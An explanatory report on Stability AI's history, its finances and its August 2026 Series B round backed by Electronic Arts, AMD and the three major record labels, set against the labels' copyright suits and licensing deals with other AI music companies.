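# Stability AI's 2026 funding round and its backers in the entertainment industry

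## What is Stability AI, and how did it turn to the entertainment industry?

Stability AI is a company that makes generative models, programs trained on many examples to produce new images, sound, video or text. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, and Cyrus Hodes founded it in London in 2019. Its best-known product is Stable Diffusion, a model released in August 2022 that turns a typed description into a picture. Within a year of that release, the company was falling behind on its bills. In June 2024, a group of investors around Sean Parker, a co-founder of Napster, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a film effects company, took control and have since steered the company towards the entertainment business. On 25 August 2026, Stability AI announced a further $76 million from investors that include the games publisher Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies: Universal Music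 Group, Sony Music Group and Warner Music Group.

### Stable Diffusion and the people who built it

A generative model learns from examples, called training data. For Stable Diffusion, these were billions of captioned pictures that the German non-profit LAION had gathered from the web. The researchers Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser describe the training in the *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group where the method began. The computer adds random noise to a picture, and the model has to predict that noise, with the caption as a clue. When the prediction is wrong, the computer slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that together determine what it produces. The developers ran roughly a million such rounds, each on 2,048 pictures. The trained model can start from pure noise, remove a little at a time, and end with a new picture that fits a caption.

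Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers to store, while the compressed version takes 16,384, or 48 times fewer. This is much of the reason Stable Diffusion could produce an image in seconds on an ordinary gaming graphics card, when people mostly assumed such work needed a data centre.

The finished weights fit into a single file. Björn Ommer, whose group at LMU Munich developed the underlying method, explained in the university's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) that the model distils billions of images into a few gigabytes. That is a few bytes per image at most, far too little to keep a copy of each. In a copyright case over the model, England's High Court likewise found that the weights hold learned patterns and that the model stores none of the works, according to JD Supra's *AI models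 trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. However, the developers Rombach and Esser had not removed duplicates from the training data, and they observed "some degree of memorization" for images that appeared in it more than once.

Stability AI then released the weights for anyone to download and run for free, a practice known as open weights. According to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (22 August 2022), the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence covered both the code and the weights. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI described the licence as permissive, saying that it allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. This helped developers, but it also meant that anyone with a decent computer could use Stability AI's main product without paying.

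Stability AI's largest contribution to Stable Diffusion, the model that made its name, was probably computing power. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company credited Esser, then at the company Runway, and Rombach, at LMU Munich, with leading the project. It also thanked LAION, the research group EleutherAI and its own staff for their support. Ommer's university likewise said that the algorithm came from Munich and that Stability AI supplied servers and extra training examples. The company said the model had trained for a month on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Rombach and Esser's own figures are 256 chips and 150,000 chip-hours, or about 24 days. The two accounts roughly agree on the time, but by Rombach and Esser's figures the model used only about a sixteenth of the cluster.

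### Early money and unpaid bills

Investors came quickly. In *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*, Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) reconstructed the first big deal from 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents. About ten days after the first test release in August 2022, an investment team member at the New York hedge fund Coatue wrote to Mostaque. Within another ten days, Mostaque was telling people he had an offer. Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation (the price a share sale puts on the whole company) of $500 million. The venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners then joined, and the deal closed on 19 September at $101 million and a valuation of $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million just weeks earlier.

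Stability AI (2022) announced on 17 October that it had raised $101 million in a round led by Coatue, Lightspeed and O'Shaughnessy Ventures. The announcement did not include the company's valuation, which Fortune and Bloomberg both reported.

By then, more than 200,000 developers had downloaded or licensed Stable Diffusion, and over a million people had registered for DreamStudio, Stability AI's own website for making images. But the company had no settled way of charging them. One former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that it had long given its models away while it looked for revenue elsewhere. Mostaque responded that a defined business strategy would have been "weird" so early on for an "applied deep tech company".

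In early 2023, the company sought more funding at a valuation of about $4 billion, according to Bloomberg, though Mostaque disputes that there were formal talks about valuation. Nobody invested at that price, but the figure continued to influence press coverage. When Hodes sued Mostaque that July, alleging that Mostaque had tricked him into selling his 15% stake for $100, Fortune (2023) wrote that the stake would now be worth over $500 million, which implies a company valuation above $3 billion. At the last price investors had paid, the stake was worth $150 million.

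Meanwhile the computing bills grew. Data Center Dynamics, summarising an investigation by Forbes, gave figures from an internal forecast of October 2023:

- Stability AI was on course to spend $99 million on computing that year, almost as much as it had raised in 2022.
- It had underpaid Amazon's cloud service by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million due for August at the end of October.
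- It owed another $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips.

In the same forecast, Stability AI planned to earn $139 million in 2024 by reselling computing capacity, about 98% of its expected revenue. It expected roughly $3 million from everything else, including its models, which suggests it did not expect its image generator to cover its own costs.

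Relations with the investors broke down in the same months. Forbes alleged in June 2023 that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he vehemently denied. Lightspeed told the company that some figures Lightspeed had recently received did not match earlier discussions. Lightspeed and Coatue both gave up their places in the boardroom that autumn, and on 24 October Coatue wrote to the company's leaders demanding that Mostaque step down and that they explore a sale.

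Mostaque was able to stay for another five months. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he held a majority of the votes and that there was no mechanism for removing him. He resigned on 23 March 2024, saying that there were "better CEOs than me to scale a business" and that he wanted to work on decentralised AI. Later press accounts, including Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing* (2026), say that the company pushed him out. There was certainly a long campaign to remove him, but judging by the votes he held, he must have agreed to go.

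Rombach, by then one of the company's most senior technical people, also quit that month. In April the company cut jobs, but reports differ on how many. UKTN's *AI startup Stability lays off 10% of staff* (2024) put the number at around 20, based on a company memo, while an anonymous source told Sifted that the "majority" of the British team would go. Both can be right only if that team had already shrunk to fewer than 40.

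In the first quarter of 2024, Stability AI reportedly took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, according to the technology news site The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*. It was therefore spending at least seven dollars for every dollar it earned. It also reportedly owed cloud providers nearly $100 million. That is much more than the few missed payments of the previous autumn would suggest, but it is plausible because computing cost $99 million a year, so a year of mostly unpaid bills would come to about that much.

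### The rescue of June 2024

On 25 June 2024 Stability AI (2024) announced what it called a "significant" investment, along with a new chief executive, Akkaraju, and a new executive chairman, Parker. The investors included the venture capital firms Greycroft and Sound Ventures and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Coatue and Lightspeed, which had fought with the old management, invested again after Mostaque left. Coatue's chief operating officer also joined Stability AI's board.

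The company did not say how much money it had received. The usual figure of $80 million is probably about right, but Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024) and SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) both give it as a reported sum, without confirmation from Stability AI.

The debt relief mattered more than the cash. According to Complete Music Update, which relied on The Information, the investors got cloud providers and other suppliers to forgive about $100 million that the company owed and to drop $300 million in future obligations. The Drum's *Weekly AI Recap* (2024) cited a Wall Street Journal report with nearly the same figures, up to $100 million in unpaid bills and around $300 million in future costs, most of them for cloud computing. Consistent with these reports,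 Akkaraju told a conference that December, "We have now a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). It is less clear why the suppliers agreed. Akkaraju said everyone thought the technology was "too important to the ecosystem to fail". A simpler possible explanation is that the company, with under $5 million in quarterly revenue, could not have paid them anyway.

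The Information reported that the rescue deal could lower the company's valuation and would likely shrink the stakes of some existing investors, who had put in more than $100 million between them. The deal was also a takeover by a new group. Munger, Tolles & Olson, the law firm that acted for Parker and Akkaraju, wrote in *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024) that the transaction would bring "new leadership and control".

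The two men who led that group came from film and music. Akkaraju had run Weta Digital, the visual effects company that worked on *The Lord of the Rings* and *Avatar*. According to the biography in Stability AI's announcement (2024), he led the development of Weta's cloud-based system for film production, which Unity Software bought in 2021 for $1.625 billion. Parker had worked with him at Weta. While Akkaraju was still making deals with investors and clearing the debts, he called James Cameron, the director of *Avatar*, to make sure he agreed that Stability AI "was worth looking at". Cameron later joined the board.

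Parker's history with the music business is longer and more awkward. He co-founded Napster, the file-sharing service that collapsed under lawsuits from copyright owners. He later became the first president of Facebook and an early investor in Spotify, which pays record companies for the music it streams. Complete Music Update immediately saw the relevance of this history to Stability AI, which was facing copyright lawsuits over its image model when Parker became chairman.

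Akkaraju also said in December 2024 that business had grown by "triple digits", meaning it had at least doubled. He would not disclose the revenue, so outsiders could not check the claim. Even doubled, revenue of under $5 million a quarter would have been small compared with the company's earlier computing bill.

### From London to Los Angeles

Stability AI's press releases reflect its move from London to the United States. Its October 2022 funding announcement came from London and San Francisco and gave London as its headquarters. The June 2024 announcement came from Los Angeles, where Akkaraju lives, but still listed a London telephone number for journalists, and news reports continued to call the company London-based. By August 2026 Stability AI had closed its London office and shifted its focus to the United States, with an office in Los Angeles, according to Tech.eu, which gives no date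 for the closure. If Sifted's source was right about the layoffs, the company may have had few employees left in London when the office closed.

The company's stated purpose narrowed in stages. Under Mostaque it aimed to build open models for "image, language, audio, video, 3D, and more", for consumers and businesses everywhere, and at one point it promised models for nation-states. The new management's plan of June 2024 was still broad. Parker listed four areas for growth, ranging from services for software developers to consumer apps, and said he was committed to the company's founding open-source principles. But his list already included production tools for film studios and independent creators, and Akkaraju spoke of a "convergence of generative AI and studio content". In its August 2026 announcement, Stability AI (2026) called itself a maker of AI products "for professional creatives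 across music, gaming, and entertainment". This description no longer mentioned language or code, which the company had included two years earlier.

Stability AI had good commercial reasons to narrow its focus. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, while Stability AI had to buy computing from the same kind of supplier without a rich partner to cover the cost. By late 2023, Midjourney, Adobe and OpenAI were selling or releasing image generators. Stability AI, a small company whose debts had been forgiven, was unlikely to beat them on scale. But it could hope to sell to studios and record companies, where its new managers had useful contacts.

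Another reason music was the more promising side was that Stability AI had trained its music generator, Stable Audio, on licensed data, meaning material used with the copyright holders' permission. This was already true under Mostaque, and it set the product apart from Stable Diffusion. Even so, Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio work, resigned in 2023 because the company maintained more generally that US law allowed it to train models on copyrighted works without permission. The new managers therefore inherited a music model that record companies could discuss without a lawsuit over its training data, but also an official position on copyright that those companies had strong reason to oppose.

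## What was announced in August 2026, and who put in money?

On 25 August 2026, Stability AI announced that it had raised $76 million from eleven investors, six of them new to the company. It plans to spend the money on its creative production software, applied research and its professional services arm, which carries out projects for particular clients. It did not say how it would divide the money.

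Thomas Laffont, a co-founder of Coatue, joined the board at the same time. Coatue's chief operating officer, Colin Bryant, had joined in June 2024 but is not among the board members in the August announcement, so Laffont probably took over his seat. The other four members are Akkaraju, Parker, James Cameron and Dana Settle, a co-founder of Greycroft. *Stability AI Stock*, a page from the private-share trading company Nasdaq Private Market, lists the same five people. None of them comes from a record company, Electronic Arts or AMD.

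### New, returning and earlier investors

Stability AI called the sale a Series B, the label investors usually give a young company's second large share sale. This was at least the third, because Nasdaq Private Market lists Series A sales in 2022 and a "Series 1" in March 2025. In each case, investors bought equity, or ownership shares. Unlike lenders, shareholders have no right to repayment on a fixed date, and they normally make money only if the company pays dividends or they later sell their shares for more than they paid.

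The August announcement lists 21 backers in all, but only eleven of them as taking part in the new round:

| Role in the Series B | Investors |
|---|---|
| New investors | Electronic Arts, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group, Warner Music Group, AMD Ventures, Pacific Alliance Ventures |
| Earlier investors who paid in again | Coatue, Greycroft, Kadmos Capital, Sean Parker, Eric Schmidt |
| Earlier investors not listed as taking part | Lightspeed Venture Partners, Mantis Capital, Sound Ventures, WPP, James Cameron, Kevin Mayer, Mark Burnett, Patrick Whitesell, Prem Akkaraju, Robert Nelsen |

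Some reports mixed up the last two rows. Interspace Music's *Stability AI Secures $76 Million Series B With All Three Majors*, for example, listed Cameron among the existing investors who joined the round. The mistake is easy to make because the announcement puts all the earlier backers in a paragraph between the new investors and the returning ones. It also mentions the advertising group WPP directly after three partners who did invest in the round, but says only that WPP has been an investor under the new management. Stability AI (2025) announced WPP's investment in March 2025, together with a partnership. It seems unlikely that Cameron or WPP put in more money without a mention, since the company was so keen to advertise its famous backers.

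"New" here means new as shareholders. Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner were already working with Stability AI, while Sony had no comparable partnership, as The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* pointed out.

Coatue has backed Stability AI since 2022, the longest of the eleven investors. Institutional Investor's *Coatue Makes Third Bet on AI Startup in Music and Entertainment* counts the Series B as Coatue's third investment in the company.

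### What the $232 million includes

The announcement's headline puts total funding at $232 million "under new leadership", which covers only money raised since Akkaraju became chief executive in June 2024. It excludes the $101 million from 2022 and just under $50 million that the chipmaker Intel put in during October 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Including those two sums, investors have supplied about $380 million since 2022.

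Intel's money came as a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares, usually when the company next sells shares. The note is a debt until it converts. It lets a company raise money quickly, before anyone has agreed what the company is worth. In return for investing early, the lender often gets a discount on the later share price. For example, if an investor lends $8 million with a 20% discount and the company then sells shares at $10 each, the loan converts at $8 a share. The investor receives one million shares, worth $10 million at the new price.

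Stability AI says the $232 million consists of two equity rounds and convertible notes. Subtracting the $76 million Series B leaves $156 million for the earlier equity round and the notes. The company did not give a figure for either.

Nasdaq Private Market puts the earlier equity round at $78 million, and *Stability AI stock*, from Forge, another marketplace for private shares, puts it at $82.5 million. Both date it to 5 March 2025, the day Stability AI announced WPP's investment. If either amount is right, the notes come to between $73 million and $78 million.

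The March 2025 round was probably the same as the June 2024 rescue. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024) put the rescue at about $80 million, citing a person familiar with the financing, and that is close to both firms' totals for March 2025. Sifted's *Stability AI seeks to steady ship with fresh fundraise from WPP* (2025) cites earlier reports that the company raised $50 million in 2024 and was looking for $30 million more, which also adds up to $80 million. If Coatue's August investment was its third, the rescue and the March 2025 round count as one.

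The new owners may instead have invested about $80 million through convertible notes in 2024, and investors may then have bought roughly another $80 million of shares in 2025, for a total close to $156 million. But Fortune (2024) reported that Akkaraju said in December 2024 that the company had no debt. If that was true, it had no unconverted notes at the time, and most of the note money arrived later. In either case, about half of the $156 million came in as notes. The announcement does not name the lenders or say whether their loans have become shares.

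### What the round implies about the company's value

Stability AI did not disclose a valuation, so the announcement does not show what share of the company the investors bought. That share is the new money divided by the valuation after the round. For example, $76 million would buy 15.2% of a company valued at $500 million after the round, but only 7.6% at a valuation of $1 billion.

The investors' share also depends on whether the valuation includes the new money. If the company were worth $500 million before the round, it would be worth $576 million afterwards and the same investors would own 13.2%.

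Forge has an estimate. It draws on certificates of incorporation, the documents that US companies file with a state and that usually set out the price and rights of each class of preferred share. The last row of this table follows from dividing the amount raised by the valuation:

| Forge's figures | Series 1 | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Date given | 5 March 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| Amount raised | $82.5 million | $76 million |
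| Price per share | $26.06 | $59.29 |
| Valuation after the round | $155 million | $493 million |
| Part of the company sold | 53% | 15.4% |

On these figures, Stability AI is worth about half of its 2022 valuation of $1 billion, but its share price has more than doubled since the Series 1. In that rescue round, investors got just over half of the company for $82.5 million, which left the earlier shareholders with less than half between them.

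The price per share is probably the most reliable number in the table. Forge lists 1,281,753 Series B shares, which at $59.29 each come to almost exactly $76 million. The valuation is less certain because it depends on the total number of shares, which may or may not include staff options and unconverted notes. For instance, if $73 million of notes had yet to convert and did so at the Series B price, the new shares would cut the Series B investors' stake from 15.4% to about 13%. Forge says it does not audit the information it receives, and its page still lists Mostaque as chief executive.

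Forge dates the Series B eleven months before the announcement. This could be a mistake, since Nasdaq Private Market dates the round to 25 August 2026, though it may have used the date of the press release. However, Premier Alternatives, another data firm, also records a funding round in September 2025, with a different amount of $100 million. A plausible explanation is that Stability AI set the terms that September and signed up investors over the following months. Private companies often sell a round in stages.

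If so, the investors' price was nearly a year old when the round became public. It would also predate the partnerships with Universal and Warner, which Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* dates to October and November 2025. The $493 million would then be weak evidence of what investors thought those partnerships were worth.

### The terms that remain private

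Several other basic facts about the round are missing from the announcement:

- how much each of the eleven investors paid
- whether one of them led the round, which normally means negotiating the price and terms for the rest
- whether any of them received special rights, such as a veto over a sale of the company or a seat at board meetings without a vote

If all eleven had invested equally, each would have put in $6.9 million and would own about 1.4% of the company at Forge's valuation. The real amounts surely vary, but the average is a small investment for a company the size of Universal or AMD.

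Young companies often disclose more than this. Eight days earlier, the AI video company Higgsfield (2026) announced a $400 million Series B and disclosed its valuation, $5.4 billion, and its lead investor, DST Global. Stability AI named three lead investors in 2022. A company may withhold its valuation because the figure has fallen, and Forge's estimate would be consistent with that, but Stability AI has given no reason.

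Other documents fill few of the gaps. Morrison Foerster, the law firm that acted for Stability AI, confirms the amount and the six new investors in *MoFo Advises Stability AI on $76 Million Series B Funding Round* but gives no terms. British company filings no longer help. They showed that Mostaque owned at least 75% of the British company until he gave up control in October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024). Since then, the only shareholder on record has been the American parent, Stability AI, Inc., according to CompTrack's *STABILITY AI LTD*. The investors hold their shares in the parent, which, as a private American company, does not have to publish a list of shareholders.

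The investors' own accounts may also give details, but large companies usually don't list stakes of a few million dollars separately. Electronic Arts has also become harder to follow, because a Saudi-led group bought it and took it off the stock market three weeks before the announcement. Of the eleven investors, only Coatue contributed a statement to the press release, in which Laffont praised Stability AI's work with artists and rights holders but did not mention the terms.

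Forge lists one important right for Series B shares, a "1x non-participating" liquidation preference, which protects investors if the company sells for a low price. Holders can either take back what they paid or give up that right and share in the proceeds like ordinary shareholders. If Stability AI sold for $300 million, for example, a 15.4% share would bring the Series B investors $46 million, so they would be better off taking back their $76 million. At $1 billion, they would choose the percentage and receive $154 million. The two options are worth the same at a sale price of around $493 million, the valuation at which they bought. These terms are common in venture capital and fairly mild, since some investors negotiate the right to take their money back and also share in what is left.

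The Series 1 shares have the same protection. Together the two groups could claim almost $159 million before ordinary shareholders, such as staff who had received shares, got anything. Any unpaid debts would normally be paid first.

### What AMD may want

AMD makes processors and graphics chips, and competes with Nvidia for AI companies' business. Its investment arm, AMD Ventures, has invested over $2 billion in AI and holds stakes in more than 70 companies, according to AMD's *Advancing AI by Investing in the Innovators Shaping the Future*. It generally invests between Series A and Series C, so a Series B is within its usual range. Neither the announcement nor SiliconANGLE's *Major record labels, AMD back $76M round for Stability AI* (2026) gives a reason for its interest in Stability AI.

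AMD's general strategy offers some clues. In SiliconANGLE's *Physical AI emerges as AMD Ventures' next major focus* (2026), Sagi Paz, who runs AMD Ventures, described investing in other companies as one of three parts of AMD's AI strategy, alongside its own research and acquisitions. AMD offers the companies it backs access to its data-centre chips, engineers who help their software run well on those chips, and introductions to customers. In return, AMD gets more software that works on its hardware.

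Stability AI had already done this kind of work with AMD. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Now Optimized for AMD Radeon™ GPUs and Ryzen™ AI APUs* describes how the two companies' engineers adapted several Stable Diffusion models to run faster on AMD chips for personal computers. This helps AMD because Stability AI publishes the models' weights, and people who run them at home or in a studio choose their own hardware. If a popular model runs badly on AMD's chips, its users have a reason to buy Nvidia's. Stability AI puts total downloads of Stable Diffusion models at more than 350 million. Many of those must be repeat downloads, but even a small fraction would be a lot of potential customers.

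AMD may also hope to sell chips to Stability AI. It has used investments this way on a far larger scale. In July 2026, it committed up to $5 billion in equity to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as part of a deal in which Anthropic will install up to two gigawatts of AMD chips (AMD, 2026). But Stability AI announced no chip purchase with its Series B, and the whole round is about 1.5% of what AMD promised Anthropic. More likely, AMD mainly wants widely used creative software to run well on its products.

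### All three majors in one round

In the Music Week article *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding with all three majors*, Paine writes that Stability AI is "believed to be the first AI company" to receive equity investment from all three major music companies in a single funding round. Paine does not say who believes this or how they checked. Stability AI did not make the claim in its announcement, though it had good reason to. Interspace Music repeated the claim as fact, while Music Business Worldwide reported the three investments without calling them a first.

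Individual major record companies had invested in AI companies before. In March 2025, Sony Music and the investment firm DNS Capital led a $16 million round for Vermillio, which helps performers and record companies license and protect their work when AI systems use it, according to Vermillio's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025). The novelty would therefore be that three competitors invested together. That is plausible, and the trade press would probably have noticed an earlier case, but proving it would require the shareholder lists of many private companies and agreement on which of them count as AI companies.

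The three major record companies' combined stake is small. By Forge's figures, they could have bought at most about 15% of Stability AI in this round, and only by supplying all the money. If all eleven investors put in equal amounts, the three would own about 4% between them. A stake that small carries few votes, so any real influence they have over Stability AI's products would have to come from their contracts with it or from undisclosed rights.

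## What have the record companies agreed with Stability AI, and why take shares?

Universal and Warner each signed an agreement with Stability AI in autumn 2025, nine or ten months before Stability AI announced them as shareholders. The contracts are private, but according to the joint press releases, the companies plan to develop software for professional musicians. Neither press release supports the claim in some news reports that the deals license the record companies' catalogues. Sony owns shares but has not announced a partnership.

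### What Universal and Warner agreed to build

Stability AI and Universal announced a "strategic alliance" on 30 October 2025 to make "next-generation professional music creation tools" for artists, producers and songwriters (Stability AI, 2025). Much of the planned work is research. Stability AI's staff will study what Universal's artists need, explore new ways of recording and composing with them, and look at how musicians adopt the technology. The artists therefore serve as advisers, but the companies did not name any of them or mention a formal panel or payment.

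Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said Universal would only support AI tools whose models "are trained responsibly", but he did not define the phrase. Universal also said it was committed to AI products that provide "accurate attribution" and compensate artists. Attribution here presumably means working out whose music contributed to a result, which is hard because every training example adjusts the same set of weights and no part of the model corresponds to a particular song. Universal presented this commitment as a general aim, so it is unclear whether Stability AI has promised to meet it.

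Warner's agreement followed on 19 November. Stability AI (2025) and Warner said they would develop professional tools for musicians to "experiment, compose, and produce using ethically trained models". They too plan to work directly with artists, again without naming any, and hope to open "new pathways for revenue". Carletta Higginson, Warner's chief digital officer, called the collaboration "an important step toward developing" such tools, which suggests there was no finished product yet.

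The two announcements came only twenty days apart, so Universal evidently did not get exclusive use of Stability AI's researchers. The companies did not disclose most other terms, including prices, launch dates and the length of either agreement. They also didn't say who would own a model that artists had helped to improve, or whether the tools would go on general sale.

Neither agreement has clearly led to a product so far. In its August 2026 funding announcement, Stability AI promoted Stable Audio 3.0, the latest version of its music generator, and a plugin that lets musicians use it inside their recording software. It did not credit Universal or Warner with helping to develop either.

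### Do the agreements cover the catalogues?

Stability AI's eleven investors put in $76 million together. The companies' announcements don't mention catalogue licences, and neither Universal nor Warner said that Stability AI may train models on its recordings or songs. In October 2026, the French news site 24matins wrongly attributed the full $76 million to the big labels, and also reported that they had licensed their catalogues to Stability AI (*Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes*, 2026).

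The word "licensed" probably explains some of the confusion. Universal and Stability AI promised "fully licensed" tools, which readers could easily take to mean that Universal had supplied the licence. But both press releases describe the existing Stable Audio models as "trained exclusively on licensed data". Those models were on the market before the alliance with Universal began, so their training data did not depend on it. Future tools could likewise be fully licensed using music from other rights holders.

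Paraphrasing has also made the deals sound more like licences. RouteNote, a music distributor for independent artists, described Warner's plans as emphasising "licensed training". Warner's own phrase for the future tools was "ethically trained models", which is vaguer and commits Warner to less.

Universal's other announcement that week is better evidence. The day before the Stability AI alliance, Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio, whose AI model generates songs. EVENTFAQS's *Universal Music Group Expands AI Footprint with Udio Settlement* (2025) reports that the deal included new licences for recordings and songs, which would bring Universal's artists and songwriters extra revenue. Universal thus announced a licence when it had granted one. It had good reasons to do so, because licences reassure artists that they will be paid and support the industry's argument that AI companies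 can and should pay for music.

Universal therefore probably did not give Stability AI a broad licence in October 2025. The contracts could still include narrower permission, such as to train a private model for one consenting artist, and the companies may have signed further agreements since. But the public evidence only supports calling these deals development partnerships.

### Sony's position

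Sony, the only major without a partnership when Stability AI announced the Series B, does not appear to have announced one since then.

Sony joined an AI policy coalition, the Alliance for Responsible Innovation in the Arts & Media, in September 2026. It was the first music company to do so, according to The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026). Membership does not commit Sony to anything with Stability AI, but like Sony's 2025 investment in Vermillio, it fits a company that is willing to work with parts of the AI industry while suing others.

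### The majors' dealings with Suno, Udio and Klay

All three majors sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Both companies let people type a description and receive a finished song, and the record companies alleged that they had copied recordings without permission to train their models. A year later the two sides were negotiating. Malik (2025), in *Major record labels are reportedly in licensing talks with AI firms*, passed on a Bloomberg report that the majors were discussing licences and also wanted a small amount of equity in both companies. Since then each major has gone its own way:

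| AI company | Universal | Sony | Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Suing, in two cases | Suing, in two cases | Partner since late 2025 |
| Udio | Settled and granted licences, October 2025 | Suing, in two cases | Settled, November 2025 |
| Klay | Granted a licence, November 2025 | Granted a licence, November 2025 | Granted a licence, November 2025 |
| Stability AI | Development alliance and shares | Shares only | Development partnership and shares |

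Under the settlements, Udio agreed to stop users from downloading the songs they generate and to build a new service. Subscribers will be able to "customize, stream, and share music" on a platform whose model is trained on "licensed and authorized" music, according to the law firm Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Warner made its deals with Udio and Stability AI on the same day. The American Federation of Musicians has since sued Universal and Warner over money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

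Sony is the only major without a Udio deal, according to Moon (2026) in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*. It sued Udio again in July 2026 over about 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Sony had first tried to add more recordings to its original lawsuit, but the court refused, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

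Suno and Warner had become partners by early December 2025. Suno's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), described the deal as a collaboration on "next-generation licensed AI music". As part of the deal, Suno also took over Songkick, a live music service. On 9 September 2026, Suno released v6, a model developed with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe, according to Le Fil IA's *Suno veut faire la paix avec l’industrie musicale* (2026).

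Universal and Sony sued Suno again nine days later. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) described them as the two majors still without a Suno deal. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). The new lawsuit covers 60,202 recordings, compared with 560 in the original. The judge had said that the extra works belonged in a parallel case, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

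Universal and Sony want damages of up to $150,000 per recording, according to Le Fil IA. At that rate, Suno could owe up to $84 million in the original case and just over $9 billion in the new one, which covers far more recordings. Any actual award would probably be far lower, but the threat alone gives Suno a reason to settle.

Suno admitted in its reply to the new lawsuit that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had used a program called YT-DLP to download audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It denies that this was illegal. Its main defence is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether the rule applies.

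The first court decision on that defence is still some way off. Both sides have until 22 June 2027 to ask the judge to decide the original case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno wants the newer case to wait for that ruling. It argues that the original case may settle three questions for both:

- whether training on the recordings was fair use
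- whether the record companies can rely on "market dilution", the theory that a flood of AI-made songs harms the market for existing music even when no generated song copies a particular recording
- whether YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that makes its audio harder to download, counts as a protection that US law forbids people to bypass

The startup Klay is the closest precedent for all three majors backing one AI company. In November 2025, each major and each of their publishing arms signed a separate agreement with it, according to *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (North State Journal, 2025). Klay was then building a streaming service on which users could remake songs with AI tools. It was the first AI music service to reach deals with all three, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New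 AI Streaming Service* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). The majors licensed their works to Klay, but the Stability AI announcements mention no such license.

The major record companies sue AI companies that they say took music without asking, and they make deals with those that accept their terms. Universal did both with Udio. RouteNote observed that the industry's approach to AI "can sometimes appear contradictory", but it is more consistent than that. The majors disagree mainly over which terms are good enough, and Sony has so far been the hardest to satisfy.

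### How a share differs from a licence

A licence is permission to use a work in a way that copyright would otherwise forbid. The contract sets out which works it covers, what the licensed company may do with them, for how long and at what price. A licence can permit a company to train a model without permitting it to let users remix a named song, or the reverse. The price can be a fixed fee, a payment for each use or a percentage of revenue.

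Recorded music usually involves two copyrights. Record companies tend to control the one on the recording, and music publishers the one on the song's melody and words. An AI company that wants to train on a record may need permission for both, which is why Klay also signed with the major record companies' publishing arms.

A record company's shares in Stability AI do not give Stability AI permission to use anyone's music. If Stability AI trained a model on Universal's recordings without a licence, Universal could sue it despite being a shareholder.

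Under a licence, the AI company pays the record company. In the Series B, the record companies paid Stability AI, which described the $76 million as "new capital". The majors also wanted equity from Suno and Udio in 2025, but those companies would have given them shares as part of the payment for a settlement and a licence.

Licences and shares also carry different risks. Suppose Stability AI paid a record company $1 million a year for a five-year licence. The record company would collect $5 million as long as Stability AI could pay its bills, whatever happened to Stability AI's value. Suppose the record company instead bought an average Series B stake, $6.9 million for about 1.4% of Stability AI on Forge's estimate. If another company later bought Stability AI for $2 billion, the stake would bring in $28 million, or somewhat less if Stability AI had issued more shares in the meantime. If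 Stability AI failed and left nothing for its shareholders, the record company would lose the whole $6.9 million. If Stability AI stayed private and paid no dividends, the record company could wait many years for any money.

Shareholders sometimes get information that outsiders don't, such as regular financial accounts or early news of a possible sale. How much the major record companies get depends on the terms of their investment, which are undisclosed.

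A licence can give a record company more control than a small stake. The licence can require filters or ban downloads, and the record company can refuse to renew it if the AI company breaks the terms. Universal's settlement with Udio, for example, requires fingerprinting, software that recognises a track by its sound.

### Why buy shares, then?

The record companies have said little about why they took shares. The motives they have stated are for the earlier partnerships, and come from the announcements of those deals. Universal said it wanted to connect the development of AI tools with "the vision and creative ambitions of our artists" and to create new commercial opportunities. Warner mentioned artist-friendly tools, the protection of rights and new revenue. These aims may also have led them to invest, but the partnerships already served those aims without any shares. Sony has explained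 less than either company.

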